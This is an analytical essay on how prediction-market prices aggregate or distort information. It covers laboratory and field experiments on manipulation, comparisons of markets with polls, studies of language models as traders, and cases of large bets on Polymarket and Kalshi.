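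The limits exist because makers must not offer anyone a sure profit. After a rise of 5 cents, the three bids add up to exactly 100 cents. If they rose any further, a trader could sell all three outcomes for more than the dollar that the winning one will pay. Narrow spreads therefore leave much less room for the level to drift.

The crucial assumption is that every trade involves a pair of companies. But someone who thinks 35% is too high for company B can sell B alone, and that trade depends on the level of B's price. The theorem therefore describes a market where such people are absent or too few to matter.

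Zang and colleagues reconstructed 16,036 Polymarket events with two to ten outcomes, using trades from November 2022 to March 2026. For 9,988 of these events, they had enough data to estimate both a bid and an ask for every outcome. They based these estimates on the latest trades because the records do not include standing offers.

A set of one Yes share in every outcome always pays exactly $1, but it cost more than $1, and each doubling of the number of outcomes added about 4 cents. The gap between midpoints and asks accounted for 96% of this increase. The sum of the midpoints, averaged over an event's life, did not depend significantly on the number of outcomes.

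But this average combines events at different stages. Those with three or four outcomes typically had usable prices only near resolution, when prices are most accurate, while larger events had them much earlier. Among events at the same distance from resolution, the midpoints of larger events added up to more. With 7 to 30 days to go, the estimated sum for a ten-outcome event was about 13 percentage points higher than for a two-outcome event. On the last day, the difference was between one and two points.

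This supports the claim that the level can drift, but not necessarily the team's explanation. If the level were undetermined, it could just as easily be too low as too high, but it drifted upward. People overpaying for unlikely outcomes would also cause upward drift, because events with many outcomes have many unlikely ones.

Traders also have little incentive to correct the drift. If ten midpoints add up to 113%, buying No on every outcome at those prices costs $8.87 and pays $9, a return of 1.5%. The spreads would probably take most of that, and the money is locked up until the question resolves. LMSR avoids the problem because its prices always add up to 100%.

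A reader can detect this problem by adding up the displayed probabilities of all the outcomes, but correcting it requires an assumption about where the excess lies. If the probabilities of ten outcomes total 113%, dividing each by 1.13 turns 40% into 35.4% and 5% into 4.4%. Subtracting 1.3 points from each, which is correct if every offer has shifted by the same amount, gives 38.7% and 3.7%.

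## Laboratory experiments: known beliefs, different rules

In a laboratory market, unlike in the football contest, the people whose beliefs are known also set the price. The experimenter gives each trader a private clue and can therefore work out what each trader should believe, the average of those beliefs, and what someone who saw every clue would conclude. The average belief can be far from that conclusion, so a price can be close to one and far from the other.

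### Whether prices match the average belief

Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, put 440 people into groups of 11 for 12 rounds of trading. In each round, a computer picked one of four urns, which held 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100. The group traded a share that paid 100 if most of the urn's marbles were blue. Each trader privately saw a different whole number within five of the true count.

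Suppose the urn held 47 blue marbles. Four traders saw a number of 45 or less, which proves that blue is the minority. Two saw 46 or 47, which makes a blue majority one-third likely, and five saw uninformative numbers, which left them at 50%. The average belief is 28.8%, but anyone who saw all 11 numbers would put the probability of a blue majority at 0%.

Half of the groups traded for three minutes through an open order book. The other half used a call auction, in which people submit orders without seeing anyone else's and a single price then clears the market. Closing prices in the order book did not differ significantly from the average belief, while call auction prices were too close to 50%. Mantovani and Filippin had expected the call auction to come closer to the average belief, since traders there had no prices to learn from.

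The order book was therefore good at reflecting what traders believed, as its defenders say, but much worse at finding the answer. In 90% of rounds, the closing price was nearer to the average belief than to the truth, even though at least two of the 11 traders always had proof of the answer. In 22% of rounds, the price was on the wrong side of 50%.

The experiment also tested whether traders' caution affects the price. Mantovani and Filippin measured each person's risk aversion with a separate gamble and sorted people into cautious and less cautious groups. The standard models predict that prices in the two kinds of group should differ by about 15 points for the urns with 47 and 53 blue marbles. The average gap was never more than four points, and for some urns it was in the opposite direction from the prediction. With 40 groups and one gamble per person, the test could have missed a modest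 effect, but it should have detected one of the predicted size.

Trading also changed what people believed. In the order-book groups, traders with proof that blue was the minority put the chance of a blue majority at 4% before trading and 13% afterward, moving toward the price and away from the truth. The variance of beliefs within a group fell by more than a fifth. Metaculus forecasters who see the Community Prediction may drift toward it in the same way.

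Other laboratory markets have pooled scattered clues much better. In the best-known result, Plott and Sunder reported in 1988 that certain markets could combine traders' clues almost completely. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) describes a replication with a larger sample, which largely failed. The replication team then combined features of the original designs in a different way and found robust pooling. Details of market design that few readers see can therefore determine whether a price contains the traders' combined information.

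### The order of trades and the temptation to bluff

LMSR rewards honesty from a person who trades once, but someone who will trade again may do better by misleading the others first. A trader who is nearly sure that an event will happen could sell, wait for others to follow the price down, and then buy more cheaply. Chen, Reeves and colleagues showed in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* that traders can gain by lying in this way or by withholding their information.

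Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for this behavior in laboratory markets that used scoring rules. In some markets the traders' clues were complementary, meaning that each was of little use until combined with the others. The theory predicts more delay and more bluffing in these markets. When people traded in a fixed order, they did delay more with complementary clues, and the market pooled information more slowly, but they did not bluff more. When people could trade at any time, neither prediction held.

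Jian and Sami also compared the two forms of a market scoring rule, one in which traders type in a new probability and one in which they trade shares, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The order of trading mattered more, with fixed-order markets being more accurate than markets in which people traded whenever they liked, as they do on real platforms.

### Paying traders to distort the price

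Experimenters can also pay traders to manipulate prices. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders a bonus that depended on the median trading price. Prices were as accurate as in markets without the bonus. The other traders knew about the bonus and compensated by changing the prices at which they would accept offers.

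Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found the opposite when the manipulators had plenty of money. They added forecasters who watched the trading without taking part, then invested based on what they inferred. Without manipulators, prices were imperfect but improved the forecasts. With manipulators, prices contained no information, and inexperienced forecasters did worse than chance because their forecasts were negatively correlated with the truth. The standing bids and asks remained informative, however.

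Money is probably one reason for the difference. Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 stands at 10%, the correct probability, and a manipulator spends 58.8 to push it to 50%. Pushing it back to 10% costs 160.9 in No shares, almost three times as much. A trader who does this can expect to gain 36.8, but must have 160.9 to tie up until the question resolves. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that this kind of expected gain can attract informed traders, so manipulators can improve prices. Laboratory traders, however, have fixed budgets, and nobody richer can join them.

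The bonus in the 2006 experiment was also public, so honest traders could expect the distortion and easily discount it. A third reason is that the 2006 markets did not fully pool the traders' information even without manipulators, so there was less accuracy to lose.

### When readers stop trusting a good price

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, started with a market that worked well and studied how manipulators would affect it and the people who relied on it. Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four "managers" and ran 14 markets, for 196 in total.

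In each market, one of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. If it was Y, four of the eight traders learned that X was false, and the other four learned that Z was false. Each state had a share that paid 10 if that state was true, and trading lasted two minutes. All eight traders had reason to buy Y, but only four each had reason to buy X or Z. Y should therefore have the highest price, which reveals the true state to everyone.

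The managers saw the trading prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 if the policy matched the true state and lost 400 if it did not, while doing nothing paid 100. Following the highest price therefore earned more on average than doing nothing if that price was right more than 62.5% of the time.

In some markets, two of the traders who knew that X was false could earn 1,000 if the managers chose the policy for X. They could bid up X until it looked as popular as Y, which would confuse the four traders who couldn't rule X out. In half of the sessions, everyone learned whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and honest traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

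| Market | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| No manipulators, but people were unsure | 95.2% | 75.6% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 58.9% |
| Manipulators, but people were unsure | 68% | 58.0% |

Manipulators made the highest price wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of markets. They earned more than 600 on average, but would have earned 250 if they had left the price alone and the managers had chosen the right policy. Telling everyone about the manipulators helped a little, but not nearly enough to restore the price.

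Suspicion alone lowered earnings. Prices in the second row were as good as those in the first, but managers often ignored them or voted against them. Their votes earned 237 on average, while following the highest price every time would have earned 374. When manipulators were present, the managers' votes earned less than the 100 available for doing nothing, even though trusting the price would still have earned between 130 and 230.

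A large gap between the two highest prices was a sign that the market was reliable. In markets with manipulators, the outcome with the highest price was correct in 25 of the 28 cases in which that price was at least four times the second-highest. This is probably because two manipulators in a group of eight could narrow the gap between outcomes but seldom reverse their ranking.

People who distrust markets may trust a worse method instead. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which some participants had an incentive to mislead. Markets outperformed group discussions, but participants and outside observers trusted the discussions more.

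### Markets against polls

Experiments that give people clues about urns let the experimenter check beliefs exactly, but their questions are unlike real forecasting questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, asked about real geopolitical events in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, while still randomly assigning people to different aggregation rules.

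*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) covers more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons. Some participants traded in an order-book market and were ranked by their earnings. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and were ranked by their Brier scores. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated forecasts. But the pooled team forecasts were more accurate than market prices when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. This advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

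In the same tournament, markets beat polls or lost to them depending on the opinion pool used to combine the poll forecasts. The members of the winning polls also worked in teams, a feature the market lacked, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of trading.

Dana, Atanasov, Tetlock and Mellers (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed this problem by taking market prices and stated probabilities from the same people. Participants traded on geopolitical events and had to state their probability, from 0 to 100, before each trade. The researchers pooled these probabilities with formulas that had worked on earlier data, and the results were at least as accurate as the market prices.

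Combining the market price with the traders' pooled beliefs was significantly more accurate than using the price alone, so the price left out some of what traders knew and had just reported. There are several possible reasons. A trader with a small budget may make the same purchase whether they believe the probability is 80% or 95%. A price also retains little of a trade that later trades have reversed, whereas a pool keeps each person's latest stated belief. Finally, an order book gives more weight to accurate forecasters only slowly, as they grow richer.

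A market platform could collect the same information by asking each trader for a probability. The answers would be less reliable if traders saw some benefit in misleading others. This was not a serious concern in a research tournament, but it could be in a market with large sums at stake.

### Language models as traders

Language models are convenient laboratory traders because a researcher can run thousands of markets with them. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had teams of three models trade through LMSR on whether a fictional company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes/no signals, such as whether sales in one country had passed a threshold. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no, and the models knew how the signals determined the answer.

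The first wave consisted of 1,772 markets in January 2026 and used eight models, ranging from small ones that run on a local computer to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The markets used four rules of increasing difficulty. Each model saw one signal under the first three rules and the other two models' signals under the fourth. The table shows the average probability that the three models in a market should have given the correct answer before trading, and the probability that the median market gave it.

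| Rule for Yes | Actual signals | Mean of private probabilities | Median market |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two signals are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 75% | Almost 100% |
| All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 83% | Almost 100% |
| All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 25% | 73% |
| Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 50% | 50% |

The third row shows that a market can combine private signals in a way that an opinion pool cannot. Each model receives a Yes signal, so each puts the chance that all three signals are Yes at 25%. The right answer is 100%, but every common average gives 25%, and extremizing pushes it lower. Models trading in turn could infer one another's signals from the price. The first trade should move the price to 25%, the second to 50% and the third to 100%. The median market's price moved most of the way to 100%.

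In the last row, each model sees two Yes signals and doesn't know the third, so it starts at 50%. The correct answer is No because all three signals are Yes, rather than exactly two. The third trader can work this out only by considering why the second trader left the price at 50%. If the signal hidden from the third trader had been No, the second trader would have seen one Yes and one No. The second trader could also have inferred from the first trader's price of 50% that the first trader had not seen two No signals, so the signal hidden from the second trader had to be Yes. Knowing that exactly two signals were Yes, the second trader would have raised the price to 100%. Because the price stayed at 50%, the signal hidden from the third trader must be Yes and the price should fall to 0%, which it never did in the median market.

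Humans find this kind of problem hard too. In related experiments, most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

The median also doesn't show how bad the worst markets were. The average error was large under every rule, mainly because of the worst fifth of markets, some of which ended close to certainty in the wrong answer. Models with higher scores on a general index of AI capability produced fewer of these very bad markets, but Galanis found no significant improvement in the typical market.

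Several changes that might have helped had no detectable effect, including letting the models post public comments, giving them more rounds, telling them to plan ahead, and giving those in a second wave of 1,728 markets a summary of what had worked before. The models' comments were usually much shorter than their private reasoning, so they revealed little. The starting price had no clear effect on average but mattered under the hardest rule. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, had already found in human markets that an uninformed operator's starting price can influence how much information the market pools.

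In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models pooled information more often than the earlier models under the three easier rules. Under the hardest rule, they failed about as often but less harmfully, ending near 50% where the earlier models had often been confidently wrong. A published 50% from such a market could mean the evidence is evenly balanced, or that the traders jointly hold proof that none of them has put together.

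### Traders that share their mistakes

Each model in the Galanis markets had something different to contribute, but adding more traders may contribute nothing if they are copies of one model with the same knowledge. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The copies traded through LMSR on questions with two possible answers from a test of common misconceptions.

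The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.70. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand copies would be worth only 1.43. The markets behaved accordingly. With 5 to 40 copies, their prices favored the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, no better than the 70% that a single copy achieved alone.

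Using models from different developers reduced the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The team traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to give answers that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. In one model family, the smaller model's correlation was 0.56 without this stage and 0.80 with it, and the larger model's was 0.47 without it and 0.75 with it.

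The larger model's accuracy also rose at this stage, from 68% to 78%. Individual models can therefore forecast well even when their errors are correlated, but agreement among many copies is hardly stronger evidence than one copy's answer. A reader who treats the number of traders as evidence, or a platform that extremizes because a crowd is large, would be too confident. Misconception questions may exaggerate the correlation, since models tend to learn the same popular errors from their training text.

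To test manipulation, the team also told some of the ten agents to bet against the truth, and compared the market with a debate in which the agents exchanged arguments. With nine honest agents and one saboteur, the debate was right 74% of the time and the market 68%. With one honest agent and nine saboteurs, the debate fell to 44% and the market only to 60%. A saboteur can make persuasive arguments for free but pays more for each successive push on an LMSR price.

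### Averaged model forecasts against a human market

Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a live tournament. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. But with only 31 questions, a fairly large difference could go undetected.

Douven also compared the 15 models with Manifold's own prices and found the models less accurate. A market's closing price reflects news from the last days before an event, which the models could not have seen, so Douven also used the market price at each model's training cutoff, the date after which the model had learned nothing new. The models were still substantially less accurate.

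The large commercial models seemed to be 35.8% better than the small ones on the full set of questions, but the gap was 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved too late to be in any model's training data. Much of the apparent skill was therefore probably memory. The selection of questions also favored Manifold's prices, because each question had attracted at least 75 traders. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the models would compare with the thin markets that are common on the site.

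### Small groups and short markets

In the laboratory markets run by Choo and colleagues and by Galanis, the traders' clues were designed so that together they always revealed the answer, and everyone knew how the clues worked. On a real question, such as whether a company will release a model by June, nobody knows whether the traders' combined knowledge is enough to settle it. A price of 50% might then be the best possible forecast, and researchers lack the experimenter's main advantage, a known right answer to compare the price with.

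The groups are also small, from three to about a dozen traders, and the human markets described here lasted two or three minutes. These conditions can bias the results about manipulation in either direction. Manipulation is easier than on a large platform because no outsider can bring new money to correct a false price, but harder because everyone in the room is paid to follow the market. On a small Manifold question, a distorting trade might arrive when nobody is watching, and other users might have weeks to notice and reverse it. A two-minute market cannot show whether they would, so researchers have tested this by placing random trades in live markets.

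## Field experiments that push prices on purpose

Suppose someone tosses a coin, buys Yes shares on a live question if it lands heads and No shares if it lands tails, and tells nobody. The purchase moves the price but adds no information about the event. If the price a month after a Yes purchase is still higher than it would have been otherwise, the difference doesn't reflect what anyone knows about the question.

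We can learn little from a single bet of this kind because we can't know where the price would have gone without it. Over hundreds of markets, assigning the bets by coin flip makes the heads and tails groups similar on average, even in the news that arrives later. A lasting gap between the groups' average prices must therefore come from the bets.

### Random bets on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi ran the first large experiment of this kind between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought Yes shares in one group until each price had risen five percentage points, bought No shares in another until each price had fallen five points, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

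In *Experimental evidence on price manipulability*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2023) selected markets using rules they set in advance. Each market needed at least 10 traders, had to be at least a week old with at least 30 days left to run, and had to resolve by the end of 2025. Moving the price five points in either direction had to cost less than 200 mana, about $2 at the time. They excluded markets closely related to another in the sample and self-referential markets such as "will this market resolve at above 50%?"

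The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the Yes and No groups. The table shows how much of it remained, with the range of values that the data leave plausible:

| Time since the bets | Gap between the groups | 95% confidence interval | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

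Most of the reversion in the first month came in the first week. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where the bets could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points. News also moves prices, so the estimates get less precise with time, and the true reversion after 60 days could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

Reversion in the first week depended on the kind of market:

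| Markets compared | Share reverted | Chance of so large a difference if the feature didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| More traders than the median market, or fewer | 33% or 17% | 6% |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours, or none | 51% or 19% | 4% |
| More comments, or fewer | 31% or 16% | 7% |
| Higher total volume, or lower | 31% or 19% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, or not | 47% or 23% | 10% |

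All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but none is overwhelming. Only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart on Metaculus, so the comparison in the last row rests on a small group. The features also overlap, since markets with many traders tend to have many comments, and the features were not randomly assigned. Still, no group of markets in the experiment completely corrected the bets. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, 37% of the shock had disappeared after a week.

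Play money might explain the slow correction. In September 2024, Manifold announced markets in Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi bet on 110 of these markets, moving each price up or down by four points at random. They chose four points because their first results were already circulating and they worried that a string of five-point moves would look suspicious. The average bet cost $15.72 and the largest $175.

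The gap shrank from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days, a reversion of 42%. This looks faster than in the main experiment, but the sample is small, and the true gap after six days could be anywhere from 1.8 to 7.5 points. Among markets that had traded in the previous 24 hours, reversion was similar, at 43% in Sweepcash and 51% in mana. Manifold discontinued Sweepcash markets in February 2025, on the day the data collection was due to end.

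### Why part of a shock lasts when nobody changes their mind

A price can stay high after a bet even if the bet doesn't change other traders' beliefs. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders who held fixed beliefs, spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each had 100 to spend and logarithmic utility, and they traded with a constant-product market maker that held 1,000 shares of each kind. The price settled at 50%. An outsider then pushed it to 55%, and only 40% of the shock reverted after the traders took turns adjusting their holdings.

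The outsider keeps the Yes shares, so the price can return to 50% only if the other traders together take an equally large position on No. Cautious traders stop earlier, because each further purchase adds risk. In the earlier LMSR model, traders count in proportion to their risk tolerance, and the market maker counts as one more trader, with weight b, who believes the starting price. An outsider's purchase has the same effect as a higher starting price. If the traders' combined risk tolerance is T, the share of the shock that reverts is therefore

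T / (b + T)

With 11 traders who each have a risk tolerance of 100, and b = 1,000, this gives 1,100/2,100, or 52%. The simulated pool has the same depth as that LMSR market when the price is near 50%. When Rasooly and Rozzi gave every trader a belief of 50%, the reversion was also 52%. The reversion was lower when beliefs were widely spread, probably because traders with extreme beliefs had already staked much of their money and had less left to respond with.

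Traders who learn from the price slow the correction further. In another version of the simulation, each trader's belief moved some fraction of the way toward the market price. The reversion fell from 40% to 33% when that fraction was 0.4, to 16% when it was 0.8, and to zero when it was 1.

The real markets' 44% reversion after 60 days is close to the simulated 40%, but the real markets had more traders than that simulation. A simulation with 31 traders, close to the real average of 27, produced a reversion of 67%. So some Manifold users probably either treated the new price as evidence or placed one bet and never came back. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, though the second seems likely in a market where nobody has traded for a day.

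Part of an uninformed bet's effect on the price can also last in an order book, because somebody has to hold the other side of the bet. With $100 each and logarithmic utility, the five forecasters set a price of 29.4%. Suppose an outsider buys 50 Yes shares and keeps them. The forecasters must then hold 50 more No shares than Yes shares between them, and they will do so only if No gets cheaper. The price of Yes rises to 31.6% and stays there until the question resolves.

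### How much a lasting shift matters

Learning from a price is often sensible. Suppose, using invented proportions, that three in four sudden five-point moves on a platform come from informed traders and should last, while the fourth is random and should reverse completely. A trader who can't tell them apart does best to leave 3.75 of the five points in place. If everyone traded this way, prices in an experiment made up only of random moves would revert by 25%, which is what Rasooly and Rozzi found after a week. The traders would be wrong in every market in the experiment, even though the same response is right on average elsewhere. Some mixture of informed and random moves is what allows a market to pool information.

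A lasting shift is also small relative to most prices. A five-point error that never reverted would raise the expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025, about a fifth of the difference between the best and worst opinion pools on the 899 Metaculus questions. The experiment shows that a few points of a Manifold price can be noise, but it did not test whether the other 50 or 60 points contain information. A five-point error matters more for unlikely events, where a reader may act very differently on 6% than on 1%.

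The choice of markets also limits the result, since shocks could fade faster or more slowly in deeper markets. For a market that started and still stands at 50%, the 200-mana cap excludes any pool with more than about 1,900 shares of each kind. At a price of 90%, moving up five points costs much more, so the cap excludes any pool with more than about 150. The sample therefore has few markets near 0% or 100% and none of Manifold's deepest ones. Deep markets usually attract more traders, who can correct more of an error. But undoing a shock there also costs more, and under Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a shock of a given size would last longer in markets with very large sums at stake. In the formula above, the net effect depends on whether T grows faster than b.

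The requirement that markets resolve by the end of 2025 excluded many of the most quoted questions about AI, such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very long-running markets are easier to manipulate. Anyone who corrects a price on a question about 2040 has to wait until then for the payout, or hope that other traders agree sooner.

They think their results, if anything, understate how easily people could manipulate prices, because they placed only one bet of a fixed size in each market. A manipulator could bet repeatedly, vary the amounts, or post persuasive comments, none of which the experiment tested.

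### Pushes that faded

Until this experiment, most researchers believed that manipulation rarely had a lasting effect on prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had concluded in a 2004 review that it affected prices only for a short transition period, and two earlier field experiments supported that conclusion.

In a field experiment published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on horses at racetracks, where the odds depend on how much money people have bet on each horse. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, which removed his money from the betting pool. After that, the odds could stay distorted only if other bettors had copied him. The experiment therefore measured whether people copy a random bet, without the mechanical effect that a bet left in place has in the simulations. Rasooly and Rozzi add that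 horses race repeatedly, so bettors probably agreed on the odds beforehand. In their simulations, agreement speeds up the correction.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, describe the other experiment, which they ran on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential race. They placed random trades that made up about 2% of the volume. Two of the markets depended on the candidates' vote shares. Sometimes they traded in only one, so that the other served as a comparison, and sometimes in both at once, as an insider might. Prices moved sharply but typically returned to their old level within a few hours. When they traded in only one market, the price in the other hardly moved.

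A second market on the same race gives traders an outside estimate, much as Metaculus does for some Manifold questions. Traders could also profit from the gap between the two markets without having an opinion about the election. The election probably also drew far more attention than a typical Manifold question. But Rhode and Strumpf placed only 15 bets, all on one election, so they could easily have missed a lasting effect of a point or two. The sums were also small, because no election on the Iowa markets had drawn more than $150,000 in trading by then, so 2% of the volume was at most $3,000.

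Traders have also attempted manipulation outside experiments. On October 15, 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes on the exchange TradeSports. The exchange confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the fall. A month earlier, on September 13, the price had dropped 13 points in 14 minutes. Both times it returned to its earlier level within an hour. The October seller would have lost more than 10% of the investment by buying the shares back immediately afterward. The same strategy in the September attack could have gained at most 4%.

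The October attack may have worked as publicity. It used about $20,000 and got widespread press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf therefore decline to call these attacks failures, even though the prices recovered.

Partisans had tried to push prices long before. Between 1880 and 1944, people in New York bet large sums on elections, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily each October. Bets on the 1916 presidential race totaled $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and each side accused the other of buying favorable odds. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, supposedly kept a special fund for this. Rhode and Strumpf found that prices moved after these alleged attacks but returned close to their old level within days. These cases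 have no control group, so a price could have returned because news favored the other candidate that week, even though the attack still had an effect.

### Large traders in recent elections

Traders' motives are also unclear in uncontrolled cases, because a trader who wants to create headlines can place the same orders as one who sincerely overrates a candidate. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied two years of individual trades in the 2012 presidential market on the exchange Intrade, where there was an apparent attempt at manipulation. They found that the forecasts came from the interaction of a wide variety of trading strategies.

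The same doubt applies to the best-known recent case, in which a few large accounts on Polymarket bet about $30 million on Donald Trump in October 2024. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg finding that 1% of the platform's users had caused a late-October rise in Trump's odds.

Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, reconstructed the market from blockchain records. New money going into Trump's Yes shares rose from about $0.1 million a day at the end of September to almost $5 million on October 3. Money then came in on the other side. Over the whole month, net new money came to $176 million in the Trump market and $106 million in the Kamala Harris market. This fits the idea that a large bet attracts people who disagree with it.

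Tsang and Yang also measured how far net purchases of Trump's Yes shares moved the price, by comparing hourly changes in log-odds with hourly net buying. Early in the year, a net purchase of $1 million moved a price near 50% by about 13 percentage points, but by October it moved the price by only about a quarter of a point. They conclude that the market had become much harder to manipulate.

Large bets could still move the price. Tsang and Yang's estimates for the period of the large bets range from 0.01 to 0.04 in log-odds per $1 million. If the effects of successive purchases simply added up, $30 million would move a price from 50% to somewhere between 57% and 77%. Trump's price was near 50% after the September debate and 67% a week before the vote, so the large bets could account for much of the rise. This calculation is rough, and it probably exaggerates the effect. Tsang and Yang had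 to infer whether each trade was a purchase or a sale from whether the price had just gone up or down, which builds a link between buying and rising prices into the data. The bets paid off when Trump won, but one win isn't enough to tell whether the bettors were well informed, lucky or indifferent to the price.

A case from early 2026 is closer to deliberate distortion. Bangkokbiznews (2026), in a Thai article that draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a Polymarket user called Fine-Tributary who bet more than $44,000 that Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, would become governor of California. The price rose to 96%, while polls gave Mahan about 4% of the vote. Other traders bet against him and the price gradually fell, but by then the *New York Post* and the *California Post* had reported a surge of support, and social media influencers had shared the figure.

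The two percentages measure different things, since a candidate polling at 4% early in a race can have a higher or lower chance of winning than 4%. San José Spotlight also reported that Mahan ranked above better-known rivals in the largest betting pools on both Polymarket and Kalshi, while three polls had him under 5%. Some traders may therefore have sincerely rated his chances well above his poll numbers, but no plausible reading of the race justified 96%.

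The article's headline claim, that a few hundred dollars can make somebody look like the favorite, rests on weaker evidence than the Mahan case. CNN had quoted a Kalshi market on the next Speaker of the House with only $16,000 in total trades. Judging by the order books of similarly sized markets, a bet of a few hundred dollars could move the odds by 10 points. This is an estimate of what it would cost to move the displayed price briefly, not a record of anyone doing so. Holding the price there would cost more, because traders who disagree can sell to the manipulator.

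Many markets are that thin. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) covers 7,466 markets on the 2026 US congressional races and reports that 87% of them held less than $10,000. Ten wallets accounted for 17% of Polymarket's volume on these races. The group's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of Polymarket's betting on the races. Concentration alone isn't manipulation, since well-informed people may bet more. But the published probability in a concentrated market may depend on a few people whose reasons nobody else knows.

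Fake polls can also move a price. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) is about a man who published fake polls before the midterm elections and said he wasn't trying to profit from the attention. People suspected otherwise because several high-profile cases of manipulation had occurred on Kalshi and Polymarket in the preceding months. A trader who believes a fake poll buys sincerely, so a search for suspicious trades would not find the distortion.

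### When a manipulator makes the price better

Hanson and Oprea's theory explains why some of these pushes attracted a quick response and others did not. It starts from Albert Kyle's 1985 model, which is also the origin of Tsang and Yang's measure of price impact. In this model, some people pay to find out what a share is worth, while others trade for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the share's value given that total. Informed traders make money because their orders are mixed with uninformed ones.

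Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price near some target. Other people know the average target such a manipulator might have, but not the actual one. If manipulators usually want a higher price, the market maker expects some excess buying and discounts it, so the average target has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading, like any other uninformed trading, makes being informed more profitable, so more people pay for information.

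In a small version of the model, every informed trader learns the same thing. Suppose the share's value varies around the starting price with a standard deviation of 20 cents, and uninformed orders have a standard deviation of 500 shares. A manipulator raises the standard deviation of uninformed orders to 1,500 shares.

| Informed traders | Share of the uncertainty (variance) the price removes | Average profit of each, no manipulator | Average profit of each, with manipulator |
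|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50 | $150 |
| 2 | 67% | $24 | $71 |
| 3 | 75% | $14 | $43 |
| 4 | 80% | $10 | $30 |
| 5 | 83% | $7 | $22 |
| 6 | 86% | $6 | $17 |

If the research costs $20, two people find it worthwhile without a manipulator and five do with one. The manipulator's money pays for the extra research, which raises the share of uncertainty the price removes from 67% to 83%.

This result holds only if more people can become informed. If only two people could learn the answer, they would place orders three times as large and the price would be exactly as accurate as before. If they also lacked the money for larger orders, the price would be less accurate. On a question such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive, nobody can buy the answer for $20, and there may be nothing decisive to learn.

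Traders also need a large enough reward to correct a price. Suppose a Manifold pool holds 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, and a random bet moves the price from 50% to 55%. A trader who knew that 50% was right could move the price back by paying 95 mana for 201 No shares, which would be worth 100.5 mana on average. The expected gain is 5 mana, or about 5 cents at the exchange rate during the experiment, and the trader would have to wait months for it. It is therefore unsurprising that most of the shock remained after a week.

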